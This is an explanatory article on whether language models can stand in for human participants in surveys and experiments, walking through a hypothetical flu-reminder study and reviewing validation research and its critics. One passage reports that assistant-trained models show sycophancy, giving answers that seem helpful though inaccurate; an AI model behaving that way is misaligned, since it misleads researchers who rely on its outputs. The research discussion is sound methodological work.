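# When language models can stand in for human participants in social experiments

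## How a language model is made to answer as an experimental participant

A simulated participant is a language model that a researcher has instructed to answer as if it were a person taking part in a study. Economists, psychologists, political scientists and market researchers now collect thousands of such answers, sometimes to rehearse a study on people and sometimes to replace one. They often call a set of these answers a "silicon sample". The method appeals to researchers because it is fast and cheap, and a model can fill in a thousand questionnaires in minutes. The value of the answers as evidence is much less settled. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) reviewed how researchers have tried to show that simulated answers are valid, and found little consensus on what would establish validity.

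A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. It assigns a probability to each possible next word or fragment of a word, the software draws one, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers. Developers also train most models to follow instructions, so a model asked to answer as a retired bus driver usually does so.

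### One simulated experiment, step by step

In a hypothetical experiment, a health agency tests two versions of a text reminder about flu vaccination. The control version reads "Flu vaccines are available at your pharmacy." The treatment version adds a second sentence, "A dose is reserved for you." To find out whether the extra sentence makes people more willing to get vaccinated, the agency asks how likely they are to get a flu vaccine this month, on a scale from 1 (not at all likely) to 7 (certain).

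The researcher starts with a persona, a description of a person that goes at the top of the prompt. It might describe a 67-year-old retired bus driver in Ohio who skipped last year's vaccine. A program then writes, for example, 500 of these, usually by drawing characteristics in the proportions of the population under study. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) drew age, sex, education and income to match the people in the original studies. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, gave each simulated respondent the profile of one real participant in an international climate experiment, 59,508 of them across 62 countries. (A simulated participant built from one identified person's recorded answers or interviews is called a "digital twin".) A persona can also be defined by economic circumstances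 and preferences instead of demographics. Horton and his co-authors, in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), proposed giving the model an endowment, some information and a set of preferences, as economists do with the imaginary rational agent they call *Homo economicus*, and named the result *Homo silicus*.

After the persona, the prompt gives one of the two messages, then the question and its permitted answers. The prompt can be short. One template in *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) gives the model an age and a sex, then one of two leading statements about immigration enforcement, then asks how high a priority reducing illegal immigration should be for the federal government. The model may reply only "High priority" or "Low priority", so that a program can count the replies.

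The program sends the prompt once for each persona with each version of the message. Suppose the 500 answers to the control message average 4.50 and the 500 answers to the treatment message average 5.10. The treatment effect, the average difference that the extra sentence makes, is then 0.60 points on the scale.

The calculation so far is the same as in any randomised experiment, but with a simulated person researchers can observe the answers to both messages from the same starting state. They can't do this with a real person, who cannot read the second message with a fresh mind after reading the first. If the simulated bus driver answers 4 after the control message and, in a separate session, 5 after the treatment message, his individual effect is 1. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) counts the ability to observe both answers among the method's biggest advantages. The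 advantage depends on the model keeping everything else about the bus driver the same in both sessions, which critics dispute.

Running more personas makes the estimate more precise only by reducing the noise in the model's own draws. If the simulated answers have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.0, the standard error of the effect with 500 personas per version is 1.0 × √(1/500 + 1/500) ≈ 0.06. With 50,000 personas per version, it would fall to about 0.006. The standard error doesn't measure how far the model's answers are from people's.

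### Laboratory, survey and field

The agency could have put its question to real people in several ways, and each asks something different of a simulation.

| Kind of study | What the participant does | What is at stake | What researchers measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory experiment | Comes to a room and plays a game with fixed rules, for instance paying for protection against an imaginary infection | A small real payment | Choices inside the game |
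| Survey experiment | Reads one of the two reminders in a questionnaire and ticks a number | Nothing that depends on the answer | Stated intention, 1 to 7 |
| Field experiment | Gets one of the reminders by phone and carries on with ordinary life | Time, a sore arm, protection from flu | Vaccinations in the pharmacy's records |

Collins, in *Types of experiments*, describes the typical laboratory study as using students, an abstract framing and an imposed set of rules. EGAP, a network of researchers on governance and politics, defines a survey experiment in its guide *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* as one in which the treatment is part of the questionnaire and researchers randomly assign respondents to versions. They can therefore interpret a difference between the groups as the effect of the difference in wording, plus some random noise.

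Field experiments are harder to define because the term covers a range of designs. Harrison and List (2004), in *Field experiments*, proposed looking at six factors: the subjects, the information they bring, the commodity, the task and its rules, the stakes, and the environment. List (2026), in *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments*, organises the comparison with lab experiments around selection into the study, the created environment and awareness of being studied. Natural field experiments are at the far end of the range, because their subjects do not know they are being studied. List warns firms in particular against overrating what customers say when asked, compared with what the same customers choose when nobody asks.

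Language models are best suited to survey experiments because they produce text, and a model's answer of 5 on the vaccination scale takes the same form as a person's. In a laboratory game, a model can type a choice, but the payment doesn't matter to it the way ten dollars matters to a student. In the field experiment, the outcome is an actual injection, and a model can at most write down what a person would do.

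Internal validity is the degree to which the treatment, and nothing else, produced the difference between the groups. Suppose the agency had not assigned people at random, and pensioners made up 60 percent of the treatment group but 40 percent of the control group. If pensioners answer one point higher than others whatever they read, the groups would differ by (0.6 − 0.4) × 1 = 0.2 points even if the message had no effect. External validity is the degree to which a result holds for other people, places, times and outcomes. If the reminder raises stated intention but the pharmacy then vaccinates 31 of every 100 people in each group, the reminder has had no effect on behaviour. EGAP cites research by Boas and colleagues in which information about corruption had very different effects on support for incumbents in a survey experiment and in a field experiment in the same setting. A simulation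 that matched the survey experiment perfectly would still differ from the field experiment.

### What it means for a simulation to match

Suppose the agency now runs the survey experiment on 1,000 real people, 500 per version. The two groups' means are 4.20 and 4.50, an effect of 0.30 points. These results are the human benchmark for the simulation, which produced an effect of 0.60 points.

Effects measured in raw points are hard to compare across studies that use different scales, so researchers usually divide the effect by the standard deviation of the answers, which is roughly the typical distance of an answer from the mean. If half a group answers 2 and half answers 6, the standard deviation is 2; if half answers 3 and half answers 5, it is 1. If answers about vaccination have a standard deviation of 2.0 in the human sample and 1.0 in the simulated one, the standardised effect size is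 0.30 / 2.0 = 0.15 for people and 0.60 / 1.0 = 0.60 for the model. The model then overstates the effect by a factor of two in points and by a factor of four after standardising. Hullman and colleagues single out this distortion because several comparisons have found that simulated answers vary less than human ones.

When they have many studies or messages, researchers also compute a correlation between simulated and human effects. The correlation depends on the order and relative spacing of the effects, but not on their overall scale. If four reminders have effects of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 on people, and 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80 in the simulation, the correlation is r = 1.00 even though every simulated effect is double the real one.

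A simulation may therefore have to match people on the direction or ranking of effects, on their size, or on the full distribution of answers, and success on one guarantees little about the others. In the invented example, the agency's simulation gets the direction right, since both effects are positive, but gets the size and spread wrong. Published results often look similar. Ashokkumar and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) compared simulated answers across the conditions of 70 American survey experiments. The effects derived from GPT-4 correlated strongly with the real ones but systematically overestimated them. Such estimates could be good enough for an agency that only wants to know which of ten reminders to test first, but not for one that needs to know how many extra doses to order.

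A model can also match people's answers while missing the treatment effect. A model that ignores the reminder might return a mean of 4.35 and a standard deviation of 2.0 for both versions. Against the human means of 4.20 and 4.50, it is off by only 0.15 points in each group, and its histograms look convincing. But its treatment effect is zero, so it misses what the experiment was designed to measure. Li and Ji found a milder version of this in their climate data. On a 100-point scale, three small models missed individual answers by 24.3 to 26.1 points on average, hardly worse than two conventional regression models at 23.0 and 23.7. They missed the treatment effects by 8.7 to 9.4 points, against 4.3 to 4.4 for the regressions. Adding examples from similar respondents to the prompt improved the fit to individual answers for all three models, but it increased the error in the effects in eight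 of nine combinations of model and outcome. Newer models have overtaken these inexpensive ones, but the problem does not depend on the model, because an effect is a small difference between two large numbers.

A model can match the size of a human effect without responding to the treatment. Researchers often declare a match when the 90 percent interval for the difference between the simulated and human effects lies inside a margin fixed in advance. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish*, point out that a prediction of no effect also passes this test when the human effect is small and precisely measured. In the vaccination example, the human effect is 0.15 standard deviations with a standard error of about 0.063, so the far end of its interval is 0.15 + 1.645 × 0.063 ≈ 0.25, and a prediction of no effect would pass with a margin of 0.30.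 In the *Nature* archive, they found 58 contrasts between conditions on which GPT-4 matched the human effect with a margin of 0.20 standard deviations, and a prediction of zero also passed on 42 of them. The other 16 are evidence that GPT-4 responded to the treatments, because a model that ignored them would have produced fewer than two. They also tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on two experiments on climate norms, one of which told Americans that 79 percent of their compatriots think people should try to fight global warming. The model matched the human effect on three of four measures of intention, but zero would have passed on all three. On beliefs about what other people think, which the message was meant to change, the effect was 0.065 standard deviations for the model and 0.351 for people.

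Matching the full distribution of human responses is the most demanding standard, and many simulation studies never apply it. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2025) reviewed 21 studies in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* and found that most compared averages with human data, while fewer than half assessed variation. Most of those that did found less variation than among people. In one of their examples, a number-guessing game, GPT-4 reproduced the popular human choices of 33, 50 and 66 but picked the numbers in between much less often than people did. Missing variation may be harmless when estimating an average effect, but it removes the people of interest when the question is about the minority who react badly to a reminder.

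### Asking for a forecast instead

In the methods above, the model plays one participant, who sees one message and responds to it. A researcher can also describe the whole study to the model and ask how it will turn out. *Simulating Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2024) called these approaches "participant mode" and "observer mode" and tested both with GPT-4 Turbo on 15 published field experiments in marketing and information systems. In observer mode, the prompt set out the study's goal, treatment, outcomes, participants, duration and workflow. The model then chose among the actual finding, its reverse, and no relationship. To use this mode, the agency would describe both reminders and ask whether the extra sentence raises intention, lowers it or has no effect. In participant mode, the prompt addressed the model as "you", described one version of the experience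 without mentioning an experiment, and asked for its decision.

Observer mode picked the right conclusion 66 percent of the time, where guessing among three options would give 33. Participant mode got the direction right for 47.9 percent of findings, about the same as chance when the only options are up and down. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the automatic rewriting of each study into second-person instructions, which lost many details. The sample was also small, with only five sessions for each version. In the vaccination example, five answers per version would give a standard error of 1.0 × √(1/5 + 1/5) ≈ 0.63, larger than the simulated effect. On five further papers, published after the model's training data ended, participant mode did better, with 66.7 percent against 60.2 for observer mode. So few studies cannot establish which mode is better, and neither score measures accuracy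 about the size of effects, since Chen and colleagues checked only direction.

Other comparisons have mixed results. In *Automated Social Science*, Manning, Zhu and Horton (2024) had models act out social situations, including an auction, and separately asked the model to predict the results. The model predicted the signs of the effects well but their magnitudes unreliably. In the auction, the simulation closely followed economic theory, while the model's direct predictions of the final prices were inaccurate. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) compares simulating one persona at a time with using a single prompt for the entire group, in tests of where people first click on a screen. The separate personas matched the real distribution of clicks less closely in 96 percent of the tasks, and their written explanations were more repetitive.

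## The case for simulated participants as replacements and as aids

The health agency with two flu reminders can act on the estimate from its simulated participants, or use it to decide which reminders to try on people. The first route treats simulated participants as replacements for people. Hullman and colleagues call it "validate-then-simulate", a term they take from *Simulating Subjects* (Kozlowski and Evans, 2025). The researcher checks the model against people in one setting and then relies on it alone in a related one. The second route, "simulate-then-validate", treats simulated participants as aids to studying people. The researcher uses the simulation to narrow the options and then gathers the evidence from people. Few researchers support only one route, and several of the papers that made replacement look plausible recommend something closer to the second.

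### Conditioning a model to answer for a kind of person

The argument for replacement grew out of the criticism that language models reproduce the prejudices in their training text. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) argued that a model has many biases, each typical of a different kind of person, whereas critics had usually treated bias as one defect of the whole model. For example, a prompt describing a strong Republican brings out different associations from one describing a strong Democrat. The paper named this property "algorithmic fidelity", the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social contexts in a model mirror those within a range of human subgroups.

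People who write online are not a representative sample of the population, and Argyle and colleagues proposed "silicon sampling" to correct for this. Let V be a person's vote and B the person's background. A model trained on internet text has in effect learned P(V, B) = P(V | B) × P(B), where P(B) reflects whoever wrote the text. Silicon sampling replaces the model's P(B) by drawing backgrounds from a representative survey. Suppose that 30 percent of young people and 60 percent of old people vote for a party, and that young people wrote 70 percent of the text. Without the correction, the model would put the party's share at 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 39 percent. If only 40 percent of voters are young, the right figure is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 48 percent, which sampling backgrounds from the survey recovers. The correction depends on the model having the 30 and 60 percent right, which algorithmic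 fidelity is meant to establish.

Argyle and colleagues proposed four criteria for it:

- People cannot tell the model's responses from human ones (the "social science Turing test").
- A reader can infer from a response the background that the prompt described ("backward continuity").
- Responses follow naturally from the prompt in form, tone and content ("forward continuity").
- Relationships between ideas, demographics and behaviour in the responses match those in human data ("pattern correspondence").

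They set no numerical pass marks, and asked instead for repeated support across data sources, measures and groups.

Their tests used GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, with one simulated participant for each real respondent in an existing survey. In the first test, each simulated participant listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans. The researchers hired 2,873 people to judge these lists and the lists written by the real respondents. The judges thought a person had written 61.7 percent of the human lists and 61.2 percent of the GPT-3 lists. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 52.8 percent of the GPT-3 lists and 60.1 percent of the human lists, compared with 33 percent by chance.

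The second test asked how each participant had voted for president. The simulated Republican share was 39.1 percent for 2012, 43.2 percent for 2016 and 47.2 percent for 2020, compared with 40.4, 47.7 and 41.2 percent among the real respondents. The simulated vote matched the person's real vote 85 to 89 percent of the time. The 2020 result is more interesting because GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so the model could not have read about the election. But the prompt included each person's party and ideology, which are enough to predict most votes. Among pure independents, whose party affiliation doesn't help predict their vote, agreement was 59 percent in 2012, 62 percent in 2016 and 53 percent in 2020, the last barely better than chance.

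In the third test, GPT-3 received a respondent's answers to eleven questions and supplied the answer to the twelfth. The researchers measured how strongly each pair of answers was associated on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulated associations differed from the human ones by 0.026 on average, but overestimates and underestimates cancel in this average.

The conclusion Argyle and colleagues drew from this applies only to groups, not individuals, and only to American politics. Within those limits, they wrote, researchers can "confidently" use a silicon sample to explore hypotheses before paying for human subjects. They went further in saying that models with proven fidelity could be useful where no human data exist. But none of their three tests measured a treatment effect. For the flu agency, the tests suggest that a model may reproduce what retired bus drivers in Ohio think about vaccines,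 but they don't show whether it can predict how changing one sentence in a text message would affect those opinions.

### From opinions to experiments

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) made the same point about surveys in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*. They reasoned that opinion surveys may be easy to simulate because the internet is full of correlations between demographics and politics, and that people's actions sometimes contradict their answers. They therefore simulated classic experiments and called the procedure a "Turing experiment". A program takes the participants' details and the experimental condition and produces a written record of a simulated study. Neither the prompt nor the training data should contain the original study's results, though they conceded that nobody can guarantee this for a model trained by someone else. They chose prompt wordings by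 how often the model gave a usable reply and only then looked at the results, to avoid adjusting the prompt until the expected finding appeared.

One experiment was the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. The 10,000 simulated pairings differed only in the players' titles and surnames, such as Ms. Huang and Mr. Wagner. With the largest model tested, responders almost always accepted $5 or more and rarely accepted $0 or $1, much as people do. The smaller models gave the same acceptance rate whatever the offer. In the large model, simulated men accepted $2 from a woman about 60 percent of the time, while simulated women accepted $2 from a man about 20 percent of the time. Human studies report gender differences in this game, but not consistent ones, so this gap is a reason to be wary of relying on the model.

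Aher and colleagues also simulated Stanley Milgram's 1963 obedience study, in which an experimenter orders the participant to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, which the participant does not know are fake. In the original, 26 of 40 people continued to the end, and in the simulation 75 of 100 simulated participants did. With 40 people, the human figure of 65 percent has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so the two results are compatible. Because the model's training data almost certainly included accounts of Milgram's study, the researchers also wrote a new obedience scenario.

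In their last experiment, Aher and colleagues asked simulated participants to estimate obscure quantities, such as the melting point of aluminium, for which people's guesses vary widely. With one of the newer models, most simulated participants gave exactly the right answer to all ten questions, which made the simulation less realistic than with older models. They called this "hyper-accuracy distortion" and suspected that it came from the training developers use to make models truthful. They claim only that their method shows which behaviours a given model reproduces and which it distorts.

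The economist John Horton gave the idea a different justification in the 2023 version of *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*. His case for *Homo silicus* is that developers design models to respond as a person would, and that the training text is full of people discussing what to buy, how to bargain and what wage to ask for. Horton answered the objection that economists distrust what people say, as opposed to what they do, by arguing that much of this text is candid reasoning about how to act. Another objection is that online writers are unrepresentative. He replied that economists mostly ask about the direction of an effect, such as whether demand falls when the price rises, and expect it to be the same for nearly everyone.

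One of his replications uses a question from the 1980s, when Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler asked Canadians whether it was fair for a hardware store to raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a storm. About 82 percent called it unfair or very unfair. The 2026 revision of *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, by Horton, Apostolos Filippas and Benjamin Manning, tests the question on GPT-4 with six political personas, from socialist to libertarian, and new prices of $16, $20, $40 and $100. The left-leaning personas always objected to the $20 price, and objections grew with the size of the increase. To check for memorised answers, they also changed the goods (bread before a holiday, sunscreen before a heatwave), had GPT-4 write versions meant to break the pattern, and translated the question into ten languages. In the first two tests, left-leaning personas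 never rated the increases as fairer than right-leaning ones did. In translation the pattern was weaker, and liberal personas were slightly more tolerant of the increases than conservative ones.

In that revision, the libertarian and socialist personas were about 2.3 points apart on the four-point fairness scale, while raising the price from $16 to $100 moved the average answer by only about half a point. In about half of the combinations of persona and price, all 100 answers were identical. The political label in the prompt therefore largely decided the answer, and there is no human benchmark for the size of that gap because the original study reported little about its respondents' politics. The replication succeeded where human data exist, but the extension beyond those data remains a hypothesis.

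The same revision includes a small example of the full validate-then-simulate approach. In a dictator game, one player alone decides how to divide money with another. Without personas, the models' choices were quite unlike those of the people in the original study. Horton, Filippas and Manning then created three personas, one that cares only about the total payout, one only about fairness and one only about itself, and found the mixture that best reproduced the human choices. For GPT-4o, it was 37 percent total payout, 10 percent fairness and 53 percent self-interest. The researchers applied the mixtures, unchanged, to more complicated two-stage games. The average squared error fell from 0.182 to 0.094, which means that the simulated share choosing an option was typically off by about 31 percentage points instead of 43. The mixtures fitted to one game did improve the simulation of others,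 though 31 points is still a large error.

Horton and his co-authors think human studies remain necessary. They describe simulation as closer to economic theory than to data, and say its results "will still require empirical confirmation". They also disclose a financial interest in Expected Parrot, whose software runs such simulations.

OpenAI has retired the GPT-3 models that these three groups mainly relied on for their 2022 and 2023 results, and the 2026 revision calls its own early results woefully out of date. Advocates now cite GPT-4's forecasts of the results of 70 survey experiments, agents built from interviews with 1,000 people, and Centaur, a model trained further on data from psychology experiments. Centaur's developers made the boldest claim, that it can simulate behaviour "in any experiment expressible in natural language".

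### The argument from reach

Simulated participants could save money on ordinary studies, but the more ambitious argument for them is that they could allow studies that researchers can't run on people. According to Hullman and colleagues, Kozlowski and Evans suggest that once a model has proved interchangeable with people in one context, researchers might use it to simulate populations that are hard to recruit, responses to questionnaires too long or complex for most people to finish, and attitudes in the past or future. They might also use it for more dangerous versions of known designs, such as the Stanford Prison Experiment, in which students played guards and prisoners. Other researchers have suggested simulating elites and small minorities. Aher and colleagues give the example of testing what to say to someone who is suicidal, where an experiment on people would lead to deaths. They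 hope that a sufficiently faithful future model could help to design better protocols.

Simulation offers the greatest benefit where nobody can check the answer. Advocates can extrapolate less by testing the model on the nearest case that has data. For attitudes in 1975, they might use surveys from 1970 and 1980 that were not in the model's training data. For a long questionnaire, they might pay a group of people to finish it. How far this helps depends on the population. The revised *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* suggests, as a rule of thumb, that simulations deserve more trust in domains well represented in digital text. Politicians and chief executives leave plenty of text and seldom answer surveys, so the argument for simulation fits them well. Recent migrants or people without internet access may be just as hard to recruit, but the training data will contain much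 less text from them.

Kozlowski and Evans caution that six characteristics of current models are likely to impair the simulation of human subjects: bias, uniformity, atemporality, disembodiment, linguistic cultures and "alien intelligence". They discuss ways to overcome each one, and conclude that validation against human data "remains essential". Atemporality matters for their own proposal because a simulated participant with no fixed place in time is a questionable source on the attitudes of 1975.

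### Simulation as a way to choose what to test

A simulation used as an aid can be wrong quite often and still be worth running. Suppose the flu agency has ten candidate reminders, and a good one raises intention by 0.15 standard deviations. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that effect at the usual 5 percent significance level, the agency needs 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.15² ≈ 700 people per group. Testing all ten reminders against a control group takes about 7,700 people. If the agency simulates all ten first and tests only the best two, it needs about 2,100.

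The human test will probably expose the mistake if the simulation favours a useless reminder, but nobody finds out if it rejects the best one. Horton, Filippas and Manning draw the same distinction between false positives and false negatives. They add that simulations may not need to be very accurate to be useful, since trained social scientists forecast the results of experiments surprisingly badly.

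Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) set out the best-known version of this position in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*. They acknowledge that results so far have been limited and that few social scientists have adopted the method. They attribute this to five challenges they consider tractable: diversity, bias, sycophancy, alienness and generalisation. Jacy Anthis explains these challenges in Miller's *Social Science Moves In Silico* (2025). Models give less varied answers than people, and they portray some social groups inaccurately, often through stereotypes. Models trained as assistants tend to say whatever seems helpful, even if it is inaccurate. A model's answers can look human but come from a very different process. For example, a model that writes fluent prose may say that 3.11 is greater than 3.9. Models also adapt poorly to new populations and settings.

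Anthis thinks that researchers can already reduce bias and sycophancy, for example by building personas from interviews, asking the model to answer as an expert on a group, or training it further on social science data. He expects alienness and generalisation to be harder to solve, perhaps requiring a general theory of how language models work. Generalisation matters for the dispute over replacement because researchers depend on it when they use a model in a setting that nobody has checked. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* argues that pilot and exploratory studies are possible now and that wider use "may soon be possible".

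Miller also quotes Luke Hewitt, one of the researchers behind the GPT-4 forecasts of 70 survey experiments. Hewitt said that if he were designing a study on trust in vaccines, he would simulate it first and use the results to supplement his intuition. He also warned that simulations could do harm if they replace human experiments, and said that in most cases researchers don't yet know whether their use is close enough to a validated use.

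Besides ranking messages, a pilot simulation can show whether answers shift with small changes in wording, produce realistic data for testing the analysis code, and help to set the sample size. In *Automated Social Science*, Manning, Zhu and Horton also had a language model propose hypotheses, build the simulated participants, run the experiments and analyse the results. Such a system can test many more ideas than a research team could. However, the model's correct predictions of the signs of effects in that study were about the outcomes of simulations, so they do not show that people would behave the same way.

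One use of simulated participants almost entirely avoids the question of how accurate they are. *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses them to find badly worded questions. The researcher submits a draft study, and the program writes 50 varied personas, puts the questions to each, and records the reasoning the model generates before it answers. It then compares these records to find questions that different personas interpreted differently. The researcher decides which criticisms to accept, and the program revises the draft.

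One draft question asked how often people had encountered online content that was made or substantially changed with AI. A persona with little knowledge of AI reasoned that it would probably not recognise such content, and answered "rarely". A persona who knew AI well reasoned that it would spot more of it, and answered "often". The question confused how much AI content people saw with how much they could recognise. The answers alone would not have shown this problem, because both were reasonable. The revised version asks about content that people *believed* was made with AI.

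Hazra and colleagues argue that a question with four incompatible readings is defective no matter who produced the readings, so neither the persona nor its answer has to be accurate. The argument is sound within limits. A model may still invent a reading that no person would have, but the researcher can dismiss it after a minute's thought, and it does not put a false result into the data. In their comparison, the tool produced more novel and higher-quality criticisms than a human pilot study did, for a similar or smaller budget. Twelve experienced researchers also tried it on their own studies and found it useful, but that is a small group, and their approval is weaker evidence than a comparison of people's answers to the original and revised questions would be.

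One statistical compromise between replacement and aid is to count simulated answers as data but correct them with a human sample. David Broska, a sociologist at Stanford, calls his version a "mixed subjects design". Researchers run the same experiment on a small number of people and many simulated participants, estimate the model's error from the cases where they have both human and simulated answers, and adjust the overall result. If the statistical assumptions hold, a poor model makes the simulated answers less useful but does not bias the result.

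### What each position would have to show

Replacing participants with a model is justified only if agreement between the model and people in the settings researchers have checked predicts agreement in the settings they haven't. A long list of successful replications doesn't establish this by itself. Hullman and colleagues argue that even under optimistic conditions, informal checks of this kind cannot rule out systematic error in a new setting. *LLMs as behavioral study participants* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, compares the problem to generating synthetic survey data before anyone has analysed the real survey, when nobody yet knows which features are important to preserve. The post is more hopeful about filling in missing answers in a survey that people have already taken.

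In a convincing demonstration, researchers would fit the prompts and personas on some studies from a defined family, such as text reminders about vaccines, then publish predictions for the rest, including the size of each effect, before anyone runs those studies. The family would have to include treatments that do nothing. Hullman and colleagues cite a comparison with 156 published studies in which language models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that were not significant in people. Without an error rate from such an exercise, the flu agency can't tell how wrong a simulated effect of 0.60 points might be, or whether it is good enough to act on.

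The case for simulation as an aid needs less evidence than the case for replacement, but it needs more than researchers finding the tools helpful. Studies chosen or revised with simulation would have to turn out better than studies designed with the same money in other ways, such as a human pilot, a panel of experts, or a chatbot asked to criticise the draft. Someone would also have to measure how well the options that simulation screens out would have worked. The agency could do that cheaply by including in the human test one or two of the reminders that its simulation ranked last. If those did as well as the ones it ranked highest, the simulation was adding nothing to the choice.

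## The case that a model cannot stand in for people

Several critics of replacing human participants with models think accurate predictions would not be enough to justify it, and some doubt that the usual tests can establish accuracy.

### An answer that nobody gave

Suppose a retired bus driver reads the flu agency's reminder and rates his chance of getting vaccinated at 5 out of 7. He may be overestimating, but he is answering for himself, and he would have to get to a pharmacy and put up with a sore arm. A model given the bus driver's persona can also return a 5, but that number doesn't describe any real patient. The economist Steve Bickley, commenting on the *Nature* study of 70 experiments, wrote that simulated respondents lack lived experience, local knowledge and a real stake in the issue.

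The psychologist Zhicheng Lin argues in *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2025) that researchers go wrong when they equate predicting text with human intelligence, treat a model as the average human, take agreement between model and human answers as an explanation of the human ones, anthropomorphise the model, treat social identities as fixed essences, or substitute model data for human evidence. An earlier version, *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research* (2024), illustrates the first mistake. When someone types "Mao Zedong was", the model predicts the words most likely to follow, even though the prompt seems to ask for its opinion. Lin expects a model trained only on English or traditional Chinese text to continue more negatively than one trained only on simplified Chinese, though neither has an opinion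 of Mao.

Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* that researchers interpret responses by imagining themselves in the participant's place. When a volunteer comparing two website designs clicks 2 on a seven-point scale, the researcher infers a preference for the first design, because in the volunteer's place the researcher would click 2 for that reason. If an alien nudged the mouse and registered a 2, the data would look the same, but the researcher would have no grounds for that inference. Agnew and colleagues grant that a model trained on human writing is less foreign than the alien, but they still think researchers can hardly put themselves in the model's place.

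Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2023), in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants*, reach a similar conclusion without relying on bodies or experience. They were responding to Danica Dillion and colleagues, who had found that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated with people's at r = 0.95. If such a model gives a surprising verdict on a scenario that nobody has put to people, people might agree with it, or some unnoticed feature of the wording might have thrown the model off. Researchers would need a human study to find out which, so the model is least useful on its own when its answer would tell them something new.

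The usual reply is that a model can forecast people's behavior without working the way people do. An insurer can use a table of past claims to predict how many 19-year-olds will crash their cars next year, without modeling how they drive. Lin himself separates functional equivalence (the same outputs) from mechanistic equivalence (the same process), and an agency choosing between reminders needs only functional equivalence.

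This reply also gives a way to measure the problem of the surprising answer. Harding and colleagues accept that a model's answer can justify a small shift in what a researcher believes, but many informal sources can do that without counting as experimental data. The size of the shift depends on two error rates. Suppose the agency gives a new message a 50 percent chance of working, and its model shows an effect for 81 percent of messages that work and 20 percent of those that don't. A positive result raises the chance to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.20) ≈ 80 percent. If the model instead shows an effect for 83 percent of the messages that don't work, the chance becomes 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.83) ≈ 49 percent, so the result gives the agency almost no information. The 81 and 83 percent figures are the highest rates in the comparison with 156 published studies that Hullman and colleagues cite. They may come from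 different models, but they show that the second case could happen.

William D'Alessandro, one of Harding's co-authors, has since described a case where copies of people were useful, in *AI Surrogacy in Psychological Research*, written with Jessica Thompson. In "behavioural cloning", researchers record people playing a game, train a neural network to copy their play, and use a second program to search for ways to change what the copies do. The search would take far too many rounds with live players. Researchers have used variants of the method to increase cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray. The copies only supply a hypothesis, which researchers then test on new human players.

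Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, doubt that a model that does well on old studies will also do well on new ones. Machine learning works best when new cases resemble the training cases. They argue that language models respond to similarity in wording rather than meaning, and they tested this with moral scenarios in which a small rewording reverses the sense. Researchers run new experiments because they differ from earlier ones, so a simulation has to extrapolate. The paper also cites a proof by Iris van Rooij and colleagues that no feasible procedure can learn, from observations alone, to respond as people do to every possible input.

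The proof counts against the claim that Centaur can simulate any experiment described in words. It matters much less to an agency with ten text messages, because it shows that failures exist but not where they occur or how common they are. The argument about strings of text is a prediction about where models will fail, so experiments can test it.

### Whether a poll is a measurement or a forecast

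The insurer's table is a good reply only if the researcher wanted a forecast. In *Frontiers in Making up People*, the computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) asks whether opinion polls are measurements or forecasts. He holds that a measurement needs a construct that exists and that someone can quantify, while a forecast predicts a quantity that does not exist yet. The number of ballots cast for a candidate is a definite quantity, and anyone may predict it by any method, including from economic growth and the president's approval rating. The percentage of likely voters who would choose that candidate today is much less definite, and no later event reveals whether a poll got it right.

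Whether a model may replace a poll depends on whether the poll is a forecast or a measurement. If it is a forecast, people's answers are one input among several, and a pollster can drop them once a cheaper input predicts the vote equally well. If it is a measurement, its authority comes from asking people, and a simulated poll is only a guess at what the measurement would have been. Recht had made the same distinction in April, in *Unreal Is Here* (2026), after the news site Axios reported a "poll" without realising that the company Aaru had simulated it. He wrote that someone who only wants to predict is "probably better off not talking to people at all".

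Real polls also rely on statistical models, because so few people answer them. In *All polls are models now*, the pollster G. Elliott Morris (2026) calls traditional polling dead and wants his profession to be more open about error. One poll put Chris Pappas 13 points ahead in New Hampshire's Democratic Senate primary, which he won by 32.

In *Polls Without People* (2026), Recht describes the standard way to correct an unrepresentative sample, which is to reweight respondents to match the population. Suppose 60 of 100 respondents are pensioners, and 70 percent of them intend to get a flu vaccine, against 40 percent of the 40 younger respondents. The raw figure is 58 percent. If pensioners are only a quarter of the population, the adjusted figure is 0.25 × 70 + 0.75 × 40 = 47.5 percent. This figure is right only if, within each age group, the people who answered resemble those who didn't.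 Pollsters use many more than two categories, and their choices can move a result by more than the published margin of error. A company selling simulated polls can therefore fairly say that conventional polls are also the output of a model.

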